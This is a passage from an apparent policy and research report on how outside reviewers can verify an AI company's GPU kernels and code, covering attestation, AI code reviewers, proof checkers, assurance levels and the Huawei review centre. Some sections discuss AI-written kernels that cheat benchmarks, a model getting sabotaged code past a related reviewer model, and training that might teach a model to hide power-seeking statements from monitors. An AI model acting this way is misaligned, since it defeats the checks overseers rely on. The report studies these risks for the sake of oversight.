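Confidentiality is an obstacle to all of this. The reviewer has to run the developer's code and data somewhere that neither side can tamper with or steal from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Reviewing one company is easier than verifying a treaty between rivals, because the reviewer can work on the company's premises under a contract. The reviewer would still have to make sure that the machine they use runs their reference.

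### What attestation adds

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. Alves and colleagues use it to control who can decrypt customers' requests for checking:

1. The verifier's machine loads an approved program into a secure enclave.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. A separate key service checks that the signature is genuine and recent, and that the hash is on its list of approved programs.
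4. If everything matches, the service releases the key, and the enclave decrypts the request and repeats the computation.

A reviewer could use the same idea to confirm that the server is running the code they approved last month, or that a training run used a particular version of the reward code. They would not have to rely on the company's own version records.

However, the hash only identifies the program. A chip will attest to a kernel with a missing wait just as it would to a corrected one. The reviewer still has to link the hash to source code that someone has read, usually by compiling the source and getting the same hash. The hash may also leave out settings, such as whether a safety filter is turned on.

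One compliant chip is not enough in a large cluster. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that mixes compliant chips with others that skip the required logging and pass along unrecorded data or instructions. They propose that each chip require a valid certificate from the chips it works with.

Attestation on GPUs is still limited. Guo and colleagues note that it works only on certain NVIDIA products, adds about 20% overhead on the H100, and might require an expensive redesign for a company using other chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government. An ordinary company has far fewer resources than such a government for attacking its own chips, but it has physical possession of them.

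People who can judge whether an enclave is secure are also scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at finding ways to break hardware. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. These are only two people's estimates, but they suggest that attestation replaces some of the need for GPU specialists with a need for another small group.

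### Where the specialist work goes

Checking a running system removes much of the routine code reading. If an engineer rewrites an attention kernel, a general engineer can repeat Token-DiFR without anyone reading the new version first, by rerunning the same reference on a few thousand tokens. This costs cents at the prices Karvonen and colleagues mention. Unlike in the earlier staffing example, the amount of work depends mainly on how many models, chips and settings the company uses, rather than on how many lines of code change.

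Much of the remaining work is building the reference, which, like a reference for a single kernel, mostly requires an engineer who understands the model. The sampling code the verifier has to copy is typically only a few dozen lines. A specialist is more useful for deciding whether to include an unusual but supposedly correct setup, such as the one with Hugging Face's software, in the comparison.

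Setting the thresholds requires statistical skill more than GPU expertise. Karvonen and colleagues found that choosing well where to cap extreme scores could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. Quantisation and rare bugs required different caps, so they suggest running several detectors side by side.

Rare faults are the main reason to keep reading kernels and proving them correct, in addition to checking the running system. An average over 10,000 tokens can show that a server is generally running the right model but miss a data race that corrupts one answer in a million. Taking more samples is not a practical solution, because catching a fault that rare with 95% probability would take about three million checked answers, even if each check were perfect.

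A specialist may also have to explain a failed check. Token-DiFR can reveal that a server's answers differ too much from the reference, but the cause could be a wrong temperature, a compiler bug or a smaller model. A general engineer can rule out the simple causes by checking the settings and trying another chip or an earlier version of the software. If the difference remains, someone has to find the kernel or compiler step responsible. This kind of work led Anthropic's engineers to consult the developers of XLA.

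## Using AI systems as code reviewers

AI adds to the shortage of reviewers by writing much of the new code that someone has to review, but it can also review code itself.

### More code for the same reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. It took about ten months. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and it was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Review changed a lot over the study:

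| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that engineers later undid didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But engineers undo a change only when they notice a problem, and a data race that occasionally corrupts an answer could go unnoticed for a long time. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so most firms will probably see a smaller increase.

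The five reviewers in the earlier staffing example have 100 hours a week and already need 133 to keep up with changes. If a similar increase made the code change 3.1 times as fast, they would need about 413.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). These self-reported figures don't show how much of the code people read before using it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

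AI agents can now write competitive GPU kernels too. A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference for fast, correct kernels for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips drew 245 submissions, and a University of Washington team won a first, a second and a third prize. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that no human wrote or edited a line of the kernels in the three entries. For the entry that took second prize, people suggested what to try next, often in a single sentence, but didn't open the source code. A reviewer who found a strange line in these kernels would have no human author to ask about it.

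The contest shows what a skilled team can get from agents on a few well-defined tasks, but results are worse on everyday work. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tested AI models on writing Triton kernels for real software projects. The kernels passed all the correctness checks in only 43% of cases, which makes review more important.

### What AI reviewers find in ordinary code

Some of the best evidence on AI review comes from the Linux kernel, whose developers discuss changes in public. Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer, built a system called Sashiko that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to examine each proposed change in several stages. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports that it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Its detection rate had been in the low 30s, in percent, a couple of months earlier.

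This is Gushchin's own measurement. He points out that some of the bugs are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so no reviewer could be expected to find them all. He has no firm figure for false alarms, but from checking reviews by hand he thinks Sashiko is rarely completely wrong. The test contains only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't measure how well Sashiko finds the bugs people usually catch.

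Salsano (2026), in *The Cost Asymmetry of AI-Generated Code*, gives a less flattering comparison. He examined an AI-generated set of patches that added 5,155 lines to Linux's networking code. Sashiko and a human expert, Andrea Mayer, both reviewed the first five patches, and Salsano compared their findings by checking each one against the source code.

| | Mayer | Sashiko |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Five weeks | Hours |
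| Cost | Not stated | About $34 |
| Real problems found | About 40 | 11 |
| Real problems that the other missed | About 31 | 2, both minor |
| False alarms | 0 | 3 |

Sashiko missed all the problems that decided the outcome, which concerned the specification, the interface to other programs and the overall design. One patch had comments citing numbered steps of an internet standard, but the code implemented neither of the relevant sections. Sashiko rated this patch the cleanest of the series. Its only "critical" finding was a false alarm based on a mechanism that doesn't exist in the Linux kernel.

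However, Sashiko found a fault that the patches' own test had missed. The code changed the destination address of a packet without updating the checksum, a total that the receiver uses to detect errors. The test passed because the numbers that differed between the old and new addresses happened to have the same sum (15 + 1 = 2 + 14). Mayer had to investigate before he could explain why Sashiko was right and why the test still passed.

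The comparison covers only one set of patches and one expert. The five weeks are also calendar time, not hours of work, so the gap in effort is smaller than it looks in the table. Mayer had seen at least one of Sashiko's findings during his review, so the two reviews weren't fully independent.

OpenAI uses AI review on a much larger scale. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that a model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. That figure measures whether developers find the comments useful, not how many bugs the model misses. Checking a comment can also take time. Several times, Trębacz thought the model was wrong about her code and found that it was right only after an hour of digging. She reports that some people have started to treat the model's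 approval as proof that code is safe to deploy.

False alarms use up the same scarce time. SRLabs, a German security firm, estimates in *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) that about 80% of its AI tools' findings were false. At that rate, if each finding takes an hour to check, an expert spends five hours for every real fault. The tools found a handful of problems that the firm's auditors had missed, but overlooked most of the critical ones the auditors found. These figures date from June 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. It still seems sensible, though, to run fault-finding AI tools only after the auditors have finished, as SRLabs does, so that the auditors can't rely on them.

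### Tests on GPU code

A good result on the Linux kernel may not carry over to GPU kernels. Linux has decades of public bug reports and review discussions for a model to learn from, while the newest GPU instructions have been in use for only a few years. Sashiko also depends on notes from people who know each part of Linux. Gushchin says that even a short list of ideas that are hard to grasp from the code can help a lot in finding bugs and avoiding false alarms. Specialists could write similar notes for GPU code, explaining for instance that a shuffle doesn't order memory accesses. This would take them a few hours, and every later review could use the notes.

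*KernelBench-Verified* includes one of the few tests of AI reviewers on GPU code. It gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 453 AI-written kernels that had passed its hidden tests and ran faster than PyTorch. The models received each kernel's source code, the PyTorch reference, and the speed and memory measurements. They then judged whether the kernel computed the same function as the reference or had gained its speed or memory savings by incorrect means.

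| Flagged by | Kernels | The paper's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 6 | 4 genuine cheats and 2 legitimate optimisations for a fixed size |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 | Incorrect algebra whose errors were too small to fail the tests |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly debatable handling of NaN and other unusual cases |
| Neither | 405 | Legitimate |

One of the genuine cheats shows how reading code can find errors that testing misses. The kernel was supposed to calculate an average over a 32,768-by-32,768 grid using a separate target value for each column, but it used the target for the row instead. With random inputs, the average over about a billion entries is almost the same either way, so the kernel passed on all four kinds of test input. Both models spotted the wrong index in the code.

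The paper looks mainly at the kernels that both models flagged. That is reasonable for detecting cheating, but a reviewer checking whether kernels are correct should read every flagged kernel, because the eight that only Claude flagged were wrong too. The reviewer would then read 48 kernels instead of 453, almost 90% fewer, but would have to trust both models about the other 405, which the paper classes as legitimate based only on the models' judgments.

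A correct flag can also come with a bad explanation. Another kernel multiplies the numbers in a row and stops when the running product reaches zero, because the rest of the output already contains zeros. Claude said the kernel gives wrong answers for rows whose product never reaches zero, but the loop never stops early for those rows, so the answers are right. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the problem as a NaN or an infinity that comes after the zero. The paper counts the kernel as a genuine cheat, but the kernel computes the right function for ordinary finite inputs. It is faulty only if NaN or infinity can reach it.

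The faults the paper describes are mistakes or shortcuts in the calculation, not missing waits or data races. Specialist reviewers add most by finding missing waits, and this test gives little idea of how well AI models find them. A team could measure this by removing waits from correct kernels, as in the planted-fault tests for human reviewers.

### When reviewers miss the same bugs

AI review is cheap enough that a team can easily add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same bugs. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the bugs, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

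*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same bugs. At Sashiko's detection rate, *p* is 0.47:

| Correlation | Bugs that both miss | Extra bugs that the second reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 6% |
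| 1 | 47% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer is worth about half as much as an independent one.

Misses are likely to be more strongly correlated when a model reviews its own code or code from a closely related model. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a shuffle makes earlier memory accesses visible to other threads. It will leave out a barrier when it writes a kernel, and it will probably approve the same kernel later. The bugs left in finished code are also the ones the model didn't recognise while writing it, so they are harder than average for that model to find.

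This arrangement is already in use. Trębacz says OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are part of the same Codex model. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), GPT-5 checks for cheating in kernels written by a version of GPT-5 with extra training. Self-review can still be useful, because a model may recognise a mistake when its task is to look for one. In the *KernelBench-Verified* test, GPT-5.5 flagged at least three kernels it had written, including the one that stops at zero. But these examples can't show how many of its own mistakes it missed.

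The correlation could be much higher if a model were trying to get harmful code past review. Trębacz mentions the risk that models will learn to write code in ways that the reviewing model doesn't catch. A model that shares its training with the reviewer may be especially good at this, since it can predict what the reviewer will overlook. A clean report from such a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't sabotaged its developer's work.

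Using a model from another company should reduce the correlation, but an outside reviewer may not be allowed to use one, because a laboratory is unlikely to let anyone send its private kernels to a competitor's servers. SRLabs has the same problem with its clients' confidential code and decided to run models on its own machines. It estimated in 2025 that hosting the most capable models would cost more than $500,000, so it chose smaller ones that need far less memory.

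A weaker model can be the better second reviewer if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 47% of bugs. A second reviewer that also misses 47%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 35% of bugs undetected. An independent reviewer that misses 60% leaves 0.47 × 0.60 = 28%.

The correlation is also fairly easy to measure. A team can give both models the same 100 kernels, each with one planted fault. If each model misses 47 faults and their misses are independent, they should have about 22 misses in common. If they have 35 in common, the correlation is about 0.5. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so the test should include the kinds of mistakes the models make in their own code.

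### Letting a proof checker decide

The best way to address correlated errors is to have the AI reviewer produce something that an ordinary program can check, such as a failing test or a proof, so that nobody has to accept the reviewer's opinion. Whether the same model wrote the kernel then matters little, because a shared mistake should usually make the proof fail.

Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, describe a system from NVIDIA and Stanford that works this way:

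1. An ordinary program translates the CUDA kernel into a form that VerCors, an existing proof tool, can process.
2. An AI model adds annotations. They state what the kernel requires of its inputs, which memory each thread may use at each point, and what stays true each time a loop repeats.
3. A guard program strips out the annotations and checks that the remaining code is identical to the original, byte for byte.
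4. VerCors tries to prove that no thread accesses memory it shouldn't and that there are no data races. If the proof fails, the AI model uses the error message to revise its annotations and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

*LARK* (2026) points out that people had to prepare each kernel by hand for the earlier tool ProofWright. Chatterjee and colleagues also extended VerCors to handle asynchronous copies and tensor cores, which the fastest kernels use.

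KernelArmor checked 740 implementations, most of them AI-written, using annotations written by GPT-6 Astra. It proved 84 safe, reported a possible bug in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74. Over half of the possible bugs were integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space the program gives it. Another 30% were misaligned memory accesses. The AI model cost an estimated $3.58 per implementation, or about $2,600 in total.

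KernelArmor was most useful while an agent was still writing the code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote kernels for 11 tasks, making seven separate attempts at each. When the agent kept the fastest kernel that passed the tests, KernelArmor could prove only 12 of the 77 final kernels safe. None of the faults it reported in the other 65 showed up at the sizes used in testing. When the agent could keep a kernel only if KernelArmor had proved it safe, all 77 final kernels had proofs and were on average only 1% slower. The agent fixed most problems with little loss of speed, for example by using 64-bit numbers for a calculation that could overflow.

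A proof of this kind doesn't show that the kernel computes the right function, so a reviewer would still need a tool such as RACER or a numerical test. Varying the sizes and number formats in the tests also helps find bugs in AI-written code. In another small experiment by Sarkar, such tests caught all ten planted bugs of the sort that AI models make, on each of five types of GPU, and raised no false alarms on 16 correct kernels.

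### Deciding what the code should do

A proof is only as good as its specification, which states what the code must do and which inputs it must handle. An AI model can write a specification too, but a program can't check whether that specification matches what people want. For example, KernelArmor's guard confirms that the AI model hasn't changed the code, but not that the model's assumptions about the inputs are true.

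One bug that Chatterjee and colleagues found was in an AI-optimised kernel that reads values from a cache, at positions listed in its input, and sets each entry to zero afterwards. If the same position appears twice, two thread blocks use the same entry, and one may clear it before the other has read it. KernelArmor reported the race. But the proof could have gone through if the AI model had added the assumption that positions never repeat. Whether they do repeat depends on the program that calls the kernel, so someone has to check that program.

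It is similarly unclear whether many of the overflows matter in normal use. One kernel multiplies a position in the batch by the number of channels, and fails when these are 65,536 and 32,768 because their product, 2³¹, is just over the limit for a signed 32-bit integer. A company that never uses such large batches could reasonably leave the kernel alone, as long as it records and enforces the limit. So KernelArmor's 582 possible bugs don't mean that 79% of the implementations give wrong answers in normal use.

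Automatic checkers can also apply the wrong rules. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six programs that accept or reject AI-written kernels with each task's written requirements. One task might forbid a library's addition routine because the kernel is supposed to do the addition itself, while another allows it as a minor final step. A checker that treats both tasks alike will get one of them wrong. Depending on the checker, between 52% and 67% of the accepted kernels that Li and colleagues could judge broke at least one requirement. The requirements cover library use and honest timing as well as correct results, so a kernel can break one and still give correct results. Some of the kernels were deliberate test cases.

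The reference in an equivalence proof can also be wrong, and AI agents sometimes draft it, as they did for Vu and Tan. If one model writes both the kernel and the reference and misreads the task the same way both times, the two will match and the proof will succeed. A person should therefore check an AI-written reference against the original definition.

To check the claim that no grader read the chain of thought, an AI reviewer could search thousands of training environments far faster than people can. But someone first has to decide whether the claim covers a filter that selects training transcripts, or reasoning that leaks into the visible answer. Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.5 to review its environments is a warning, because the model had the training code but was looking for a different problem.

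Bodkin and colleagues propose checking that somebody at the company still understands the answers to such questions. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. If the team can't explain the design and what the code does, development of that piece stops until they can. For a kernel that agents wrote, an auditor could ask which input sizes it supports, what it assumes about memory, and who checked those assumptions. The auditor would need some GPU knowledge to judge the replies, but the audit would take much less time than reading the kernel line by line.

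## Stating how much assurance the review supports

When reviewers finish their proofs, tests and reading, they have to sign a statement. Most people who rely on it will never see the evidence, so they need to know how confident the reviewers are and what the reviewers took on trust.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, favourable or not, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

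| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access and time | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company tells them | API access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Samples of training logs, computing records, internal safety documents and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
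| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Full access to all models and authority to examine any system, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

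The costs are very uncertain, and the forecast dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic looks deep enough for an audit at that level, though having the access doesn't show that anyone has completed one.

None of the four lists of required access includes a company's source code, so the amount of kernel review needed at each level is a matter of judgment. At AAL-1, nobody has to read a kernel. At AAL-2, the auditor should use statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one, and Token-DiFR could do this without anyone reading a kernel. A careful auditor would also run proofs and tests on a sample of kernels. At AAL-3, the auditor would need to check the company's own kernels and repeat the checks as engineers change them. At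 AAL-4, the auditor also has to rule out deliberate tampering, which means matching the machine code on the servers to approved source code and checking the compiler and the chips.

Higher assurance levels mainly add protection against deception, but a missing wait in a kernel is usually an honest mistake, and surprise inspections won't find it. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit may leave unknown problems in open-source code. The faults in CUTLASS and FlashInfer were problems of this kind. A kernel review should therefore report how many planted faults its methods caught, whatever level the wider audit reaches.

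### Limited assurance at the Huawei centre

Britain has had a standing team of outside code reviewers for a different technology. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010 to examine equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, an oversight board reported to the government on the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board.

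In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied with the centre's assurance and described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, and the next two reports used similar wording.

Much of the change came from trying to match source code to the software in use. The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not finish sending the full code until 2017, so the centre was still working from incomplete source code when the board reached its favourable conclusion in 2016.

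Even with the full source code, Huawei and the centre could reliably rebuild only one of four pilot products by mid-2018. No British operator could deploy the rebuilt version because it depended on other software versions that were not available in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) blamed the rebuilding problems on Huawei's build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, some tools could produce different output from the same source, and components with the same version number had significant differences.

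| Year | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Product builds matched to source | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not stated | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 1, with work on others unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in software quality |

The eight matches in 2019 came from a special project, so the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep producing matches. The HCSEC Oversight Board had also warned that a match is no evidence that the code is good. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board credited Huawei with fixing the vulnerabilities that the centre had reported, but still saw no overall improvement in quality.

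The board attributed the low assurance to the state of the code and called the centre's staff world-class. For example, Huawei's coding rules required functions that check whether data will fit in memory before copying it, but some lines in the software for a 4G base station redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. A reviewer reading the rest of the code would see a safe call and could easily approve it. An early version of the same software also contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions.

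The evidence for the team's skill is weaker because it comes from the NCSC, whose head chaired the HCSEC Oversight Board, and because Ernst & Young's annual audit excluded technical competence. A shortage of people also mattered somewhat. In 2017 the centre left three extra posts unfilled because nobody was sure what skills the matching work needed. Staff numbers fell to 34 at one point in 2019, and the board expected hiring to be difficult because demand for suitable people exceeded supply.

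But Huawei's practices also took up the reviewers' time. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. A single version would have removed most of that repeated work, and probably saved more time than a few extra reviewers could have added. An AI laboratory could likewise make better use of scarce specialists by making sure they can rebuild its kernels exactly.

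An AAL-1 auditor and the Huawei board both call their assurance "limited", but for different reasons. The auditor has seen little, whereas the Huawei centre had years of access to source code and found serious defects in it. The board could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood those defects fairly well. An assurance statement should therefore explain why its assurance is limited.

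### What Redwood could judge without the code

Redwood Research had much less access when it reviewed OpenAI's evidence about graders that had seen the chain of thought by mistake. It worked from an early draft of OpenAI's post and discussions with the company's staff. This was enough to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion that the mistake had done little damage.

OpenAI had found no clear difference between the rewards from graders that saw the reasoning and graders that didn't. A measure of how easily the models' reasoning could be monitored also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood agreed that this made a large effect unlikely. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

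A small effect could still matter, and Redwood gives an example. Suppose a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. The grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so the share affected is:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 1.5 attempts in 100,000

Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. Training could still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing the monitoring score. Whether so few attempts would be enough depends on the size of the training run. Redwood suggests the run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case about 150 million of them would be affected.

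OpenAI knows the real size but treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls it the most important fact missing from the post. OpenAI's staff also told Redwood they thought its example was unlikely, but they couldn't share their reasons.

The company published experiments that partly make up for the missing number. In all but one, more samples came under pressure from a grader than in any released model. However, the experiments measured other features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. A model might learn to hide rare statements about its goals faster or slower than it learns to sound confident.

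Access to the code would have helped only a little. Redwood could have used it to confirm what the grader received, but its main question was how strongly the training had changed the model. Answering that would require the size of the run, samples of the model's reasoning and better measurements of the grader's effect.

Redwood's verdict also depended on how it treated the missing information:

| Assumption about what OpenAI left out | Redwood's verdict |
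|---|---|
| It probably supports OpenAI's conclusion | The post looks very reasonable |
| Claims without published evidence don't count | The post looks a bit worse |
| OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade readers | The post is "absolutely not convincing" |

Redwood's own assessment came closest to ignoring claims without published evidence. This is a sensible default for an outside reviewer, because it neither accuses the company of deception nor gives it credit for evidence that nobody outside has seen. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion. Commercial secrecy may be an adequate justification, but the reviewer still can't count the secret information as evidence. One option is to let a single member of the review team see the information on the company's premises, under a confidentiality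 agreement.

Listing the gaps can also help fill them. In the first version of its review, Redwood struggled to assess key claims, and OpenAI then edited the post to answer Redwood's most important questions.

### A statement for 100 kernels

Suppose a company claims that the kernels serving its model M compute what they are supposed to compute. Reviewers examine 100 kernels. They prove 55 equivalent to a reference, only test 30, reach no conclusion on 10, and receive 5 as closed binaries. They could sign this:

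> We examined the 100 kernels that the company listed as serving model M on one type of GPU on 1 March. The annex gives each kernel's hash and 64 configurations, the compiler and driver versions, and our assumptions. For 55 kernels, we proved that the PTX computes the same function as a reference that we checked, in the listed configurations and treating numbers as exact. These kernels also passed our numerical tests. For another 30, we have test results but no proof. Their outputs matched a reference within the stated tolerances, and the same tests caught 16 of 20 faults that we planted in similar kernels. For 10 more, we could not determine whether the code is correct. For the remaining 5, we received only compiled code and reached no conclusion. We confirmed no faults. We do not conclude that all 100 kernels are correct or that model M is safe.

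The company couldn't fairly summarise this as "85% verified", because a test gives weaker assurance than a proof and the number of kernels in a group is a poor measure of its importance. If the five closed binaries handle the matrix multiplications, nearly every answer depends on them. The annex should therefore show how much of the model's computation each group performs.

A rough calculation shows why the reviewers shouldn't vouch for the whole set. Assume that each kernel starts with a 3.4% chance of a fault, in line with Vu and Tan's count of bugs in public kernels. Assume also that the proofs leave no faults and that the tests catch 80%. The chance of at least one remaining fault is then:

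1 − (1 − 0.0068)³⁰ × (1 − 0.034)¹⁵ ≈ 52%

Private kernels may have more or fewer faults than public ones. The 80% is also uncertain, because with only 20 planted faults the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%.

The reviewers could reduce the 52% chance of a remaining fault by having two specialists read the ten inconclusive kernels. At 300 lines each and 150 lines an hour, this would take 40 hours of specialist time. If the specialists caught half the faults, the chance would fall to about 42%. Getting the source of the five closed kernels and proving them correct would have the same effect, possibly without any specialist reading. If the company has that source but won't share it, the reviewers should say so in the statement. If the binaries come from a supplier such as NVIDIA, the company may not have the source.

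The statement also depends on the company's list being complete. One way to check is to record which kernels run on a random sample of servers. The reviewers have to choose the sample themselves. The HCSEC Oversight Board insisted on the same freedom for the NCSC after a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of which Huawei products HCSEC examined.

### Changes that end the statement's validity

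Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status when those conditions change. They note that there is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system should trigger a new review. The decision is easier for kernels, because a monitoring program can compare the hashes on the servers with those in the annex.

| Change | Proofs | Test results |
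|---|---|---|
| An engineer edits a comment and the compiled code stays identical | Stay valid | Stay valid |
| An engineer edits the kernel's instructions, even to fix a fault | End for that kernel | End for that kernel |
| A driver update produces different machine code from the same PTX | Stay valid | End for the affected kernels |
| The company starts using a new batch size | Don't cover it | Don't cover it unless the tests included it |
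| The company moves to a new type of GPU | Stay valid only if the PTX is the same | End |
| The calling program breaks an assumption in the annex | End for kernels that rely on it | Don't cover the new inputs |
| Someone finds an error in a reference | End for kernels compared with it | End for kernels compared with it |
| Requests start going to servers with unlisted kernels | Don't cover those servers | Don't cover those servers |

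Fixing a fault must also end the approval, because the fix can introduce another fault. In 2019, Huawei patched critical vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment within the agreed time, but the patch added a command that turned off other protective checks.

Renewing the statement often takes little effort when a computer can repeat the work. Rerunning all 3,520 proofs for the 55 kernels (64 configurations each) would take about 15 hours on one machine at SentryWard's median speed. Renewing anything that specialists approved by reading takes more work. The statement should also have a fixed end date, perhaps after 90 days, in case the monitoring misses a change. The NCSC aimed to have the Huawei centre evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, an interval that would be far too long for kernels that engineers rewrite every few months.

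### Whether a weak review is better than none

An underqualified reviewer may still find something, but a confident report can lead readers to drop other safeguards. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system contains a serious fault. The reviewer would catch 10% of such faults, but readers believe the figure is 90%. After a report that found nothing wrong, the chance of a fault is:

- in reality, 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%
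- in the readers' minds, 0.20 × 0.10 ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%

Across 100 such systems, the reviews would find two of 20 faults and miss the other 18. They would do more harm than good if they led readers to cancel their own tests or monitoring that would have caught more than two of those 18.

If the report includes the 10% detection rate, readers know that the risk has barely changed. They can keep their safeguards and still benefit from the discovery of the two faults. A weak but candid review is then better than none, unless the same money could pay for something more useful. Brundage and colleagues similarly consider AAL-1 meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. But they warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

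Qualified reviewers can be overconfident too, as the favourable Huawei report of 2016 shows. The later reports offered less assurance but were more useful. In 2018 the centre told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, which gave them specific risks to manage.

Large developers in Illinois will have to undergo yearly audits starting in 2028. An auditor who can't judge GPU code could still check the company's procedures, list the kernels as outside the audit's scope, and explain that nobody on the audit team was qualified to review them.
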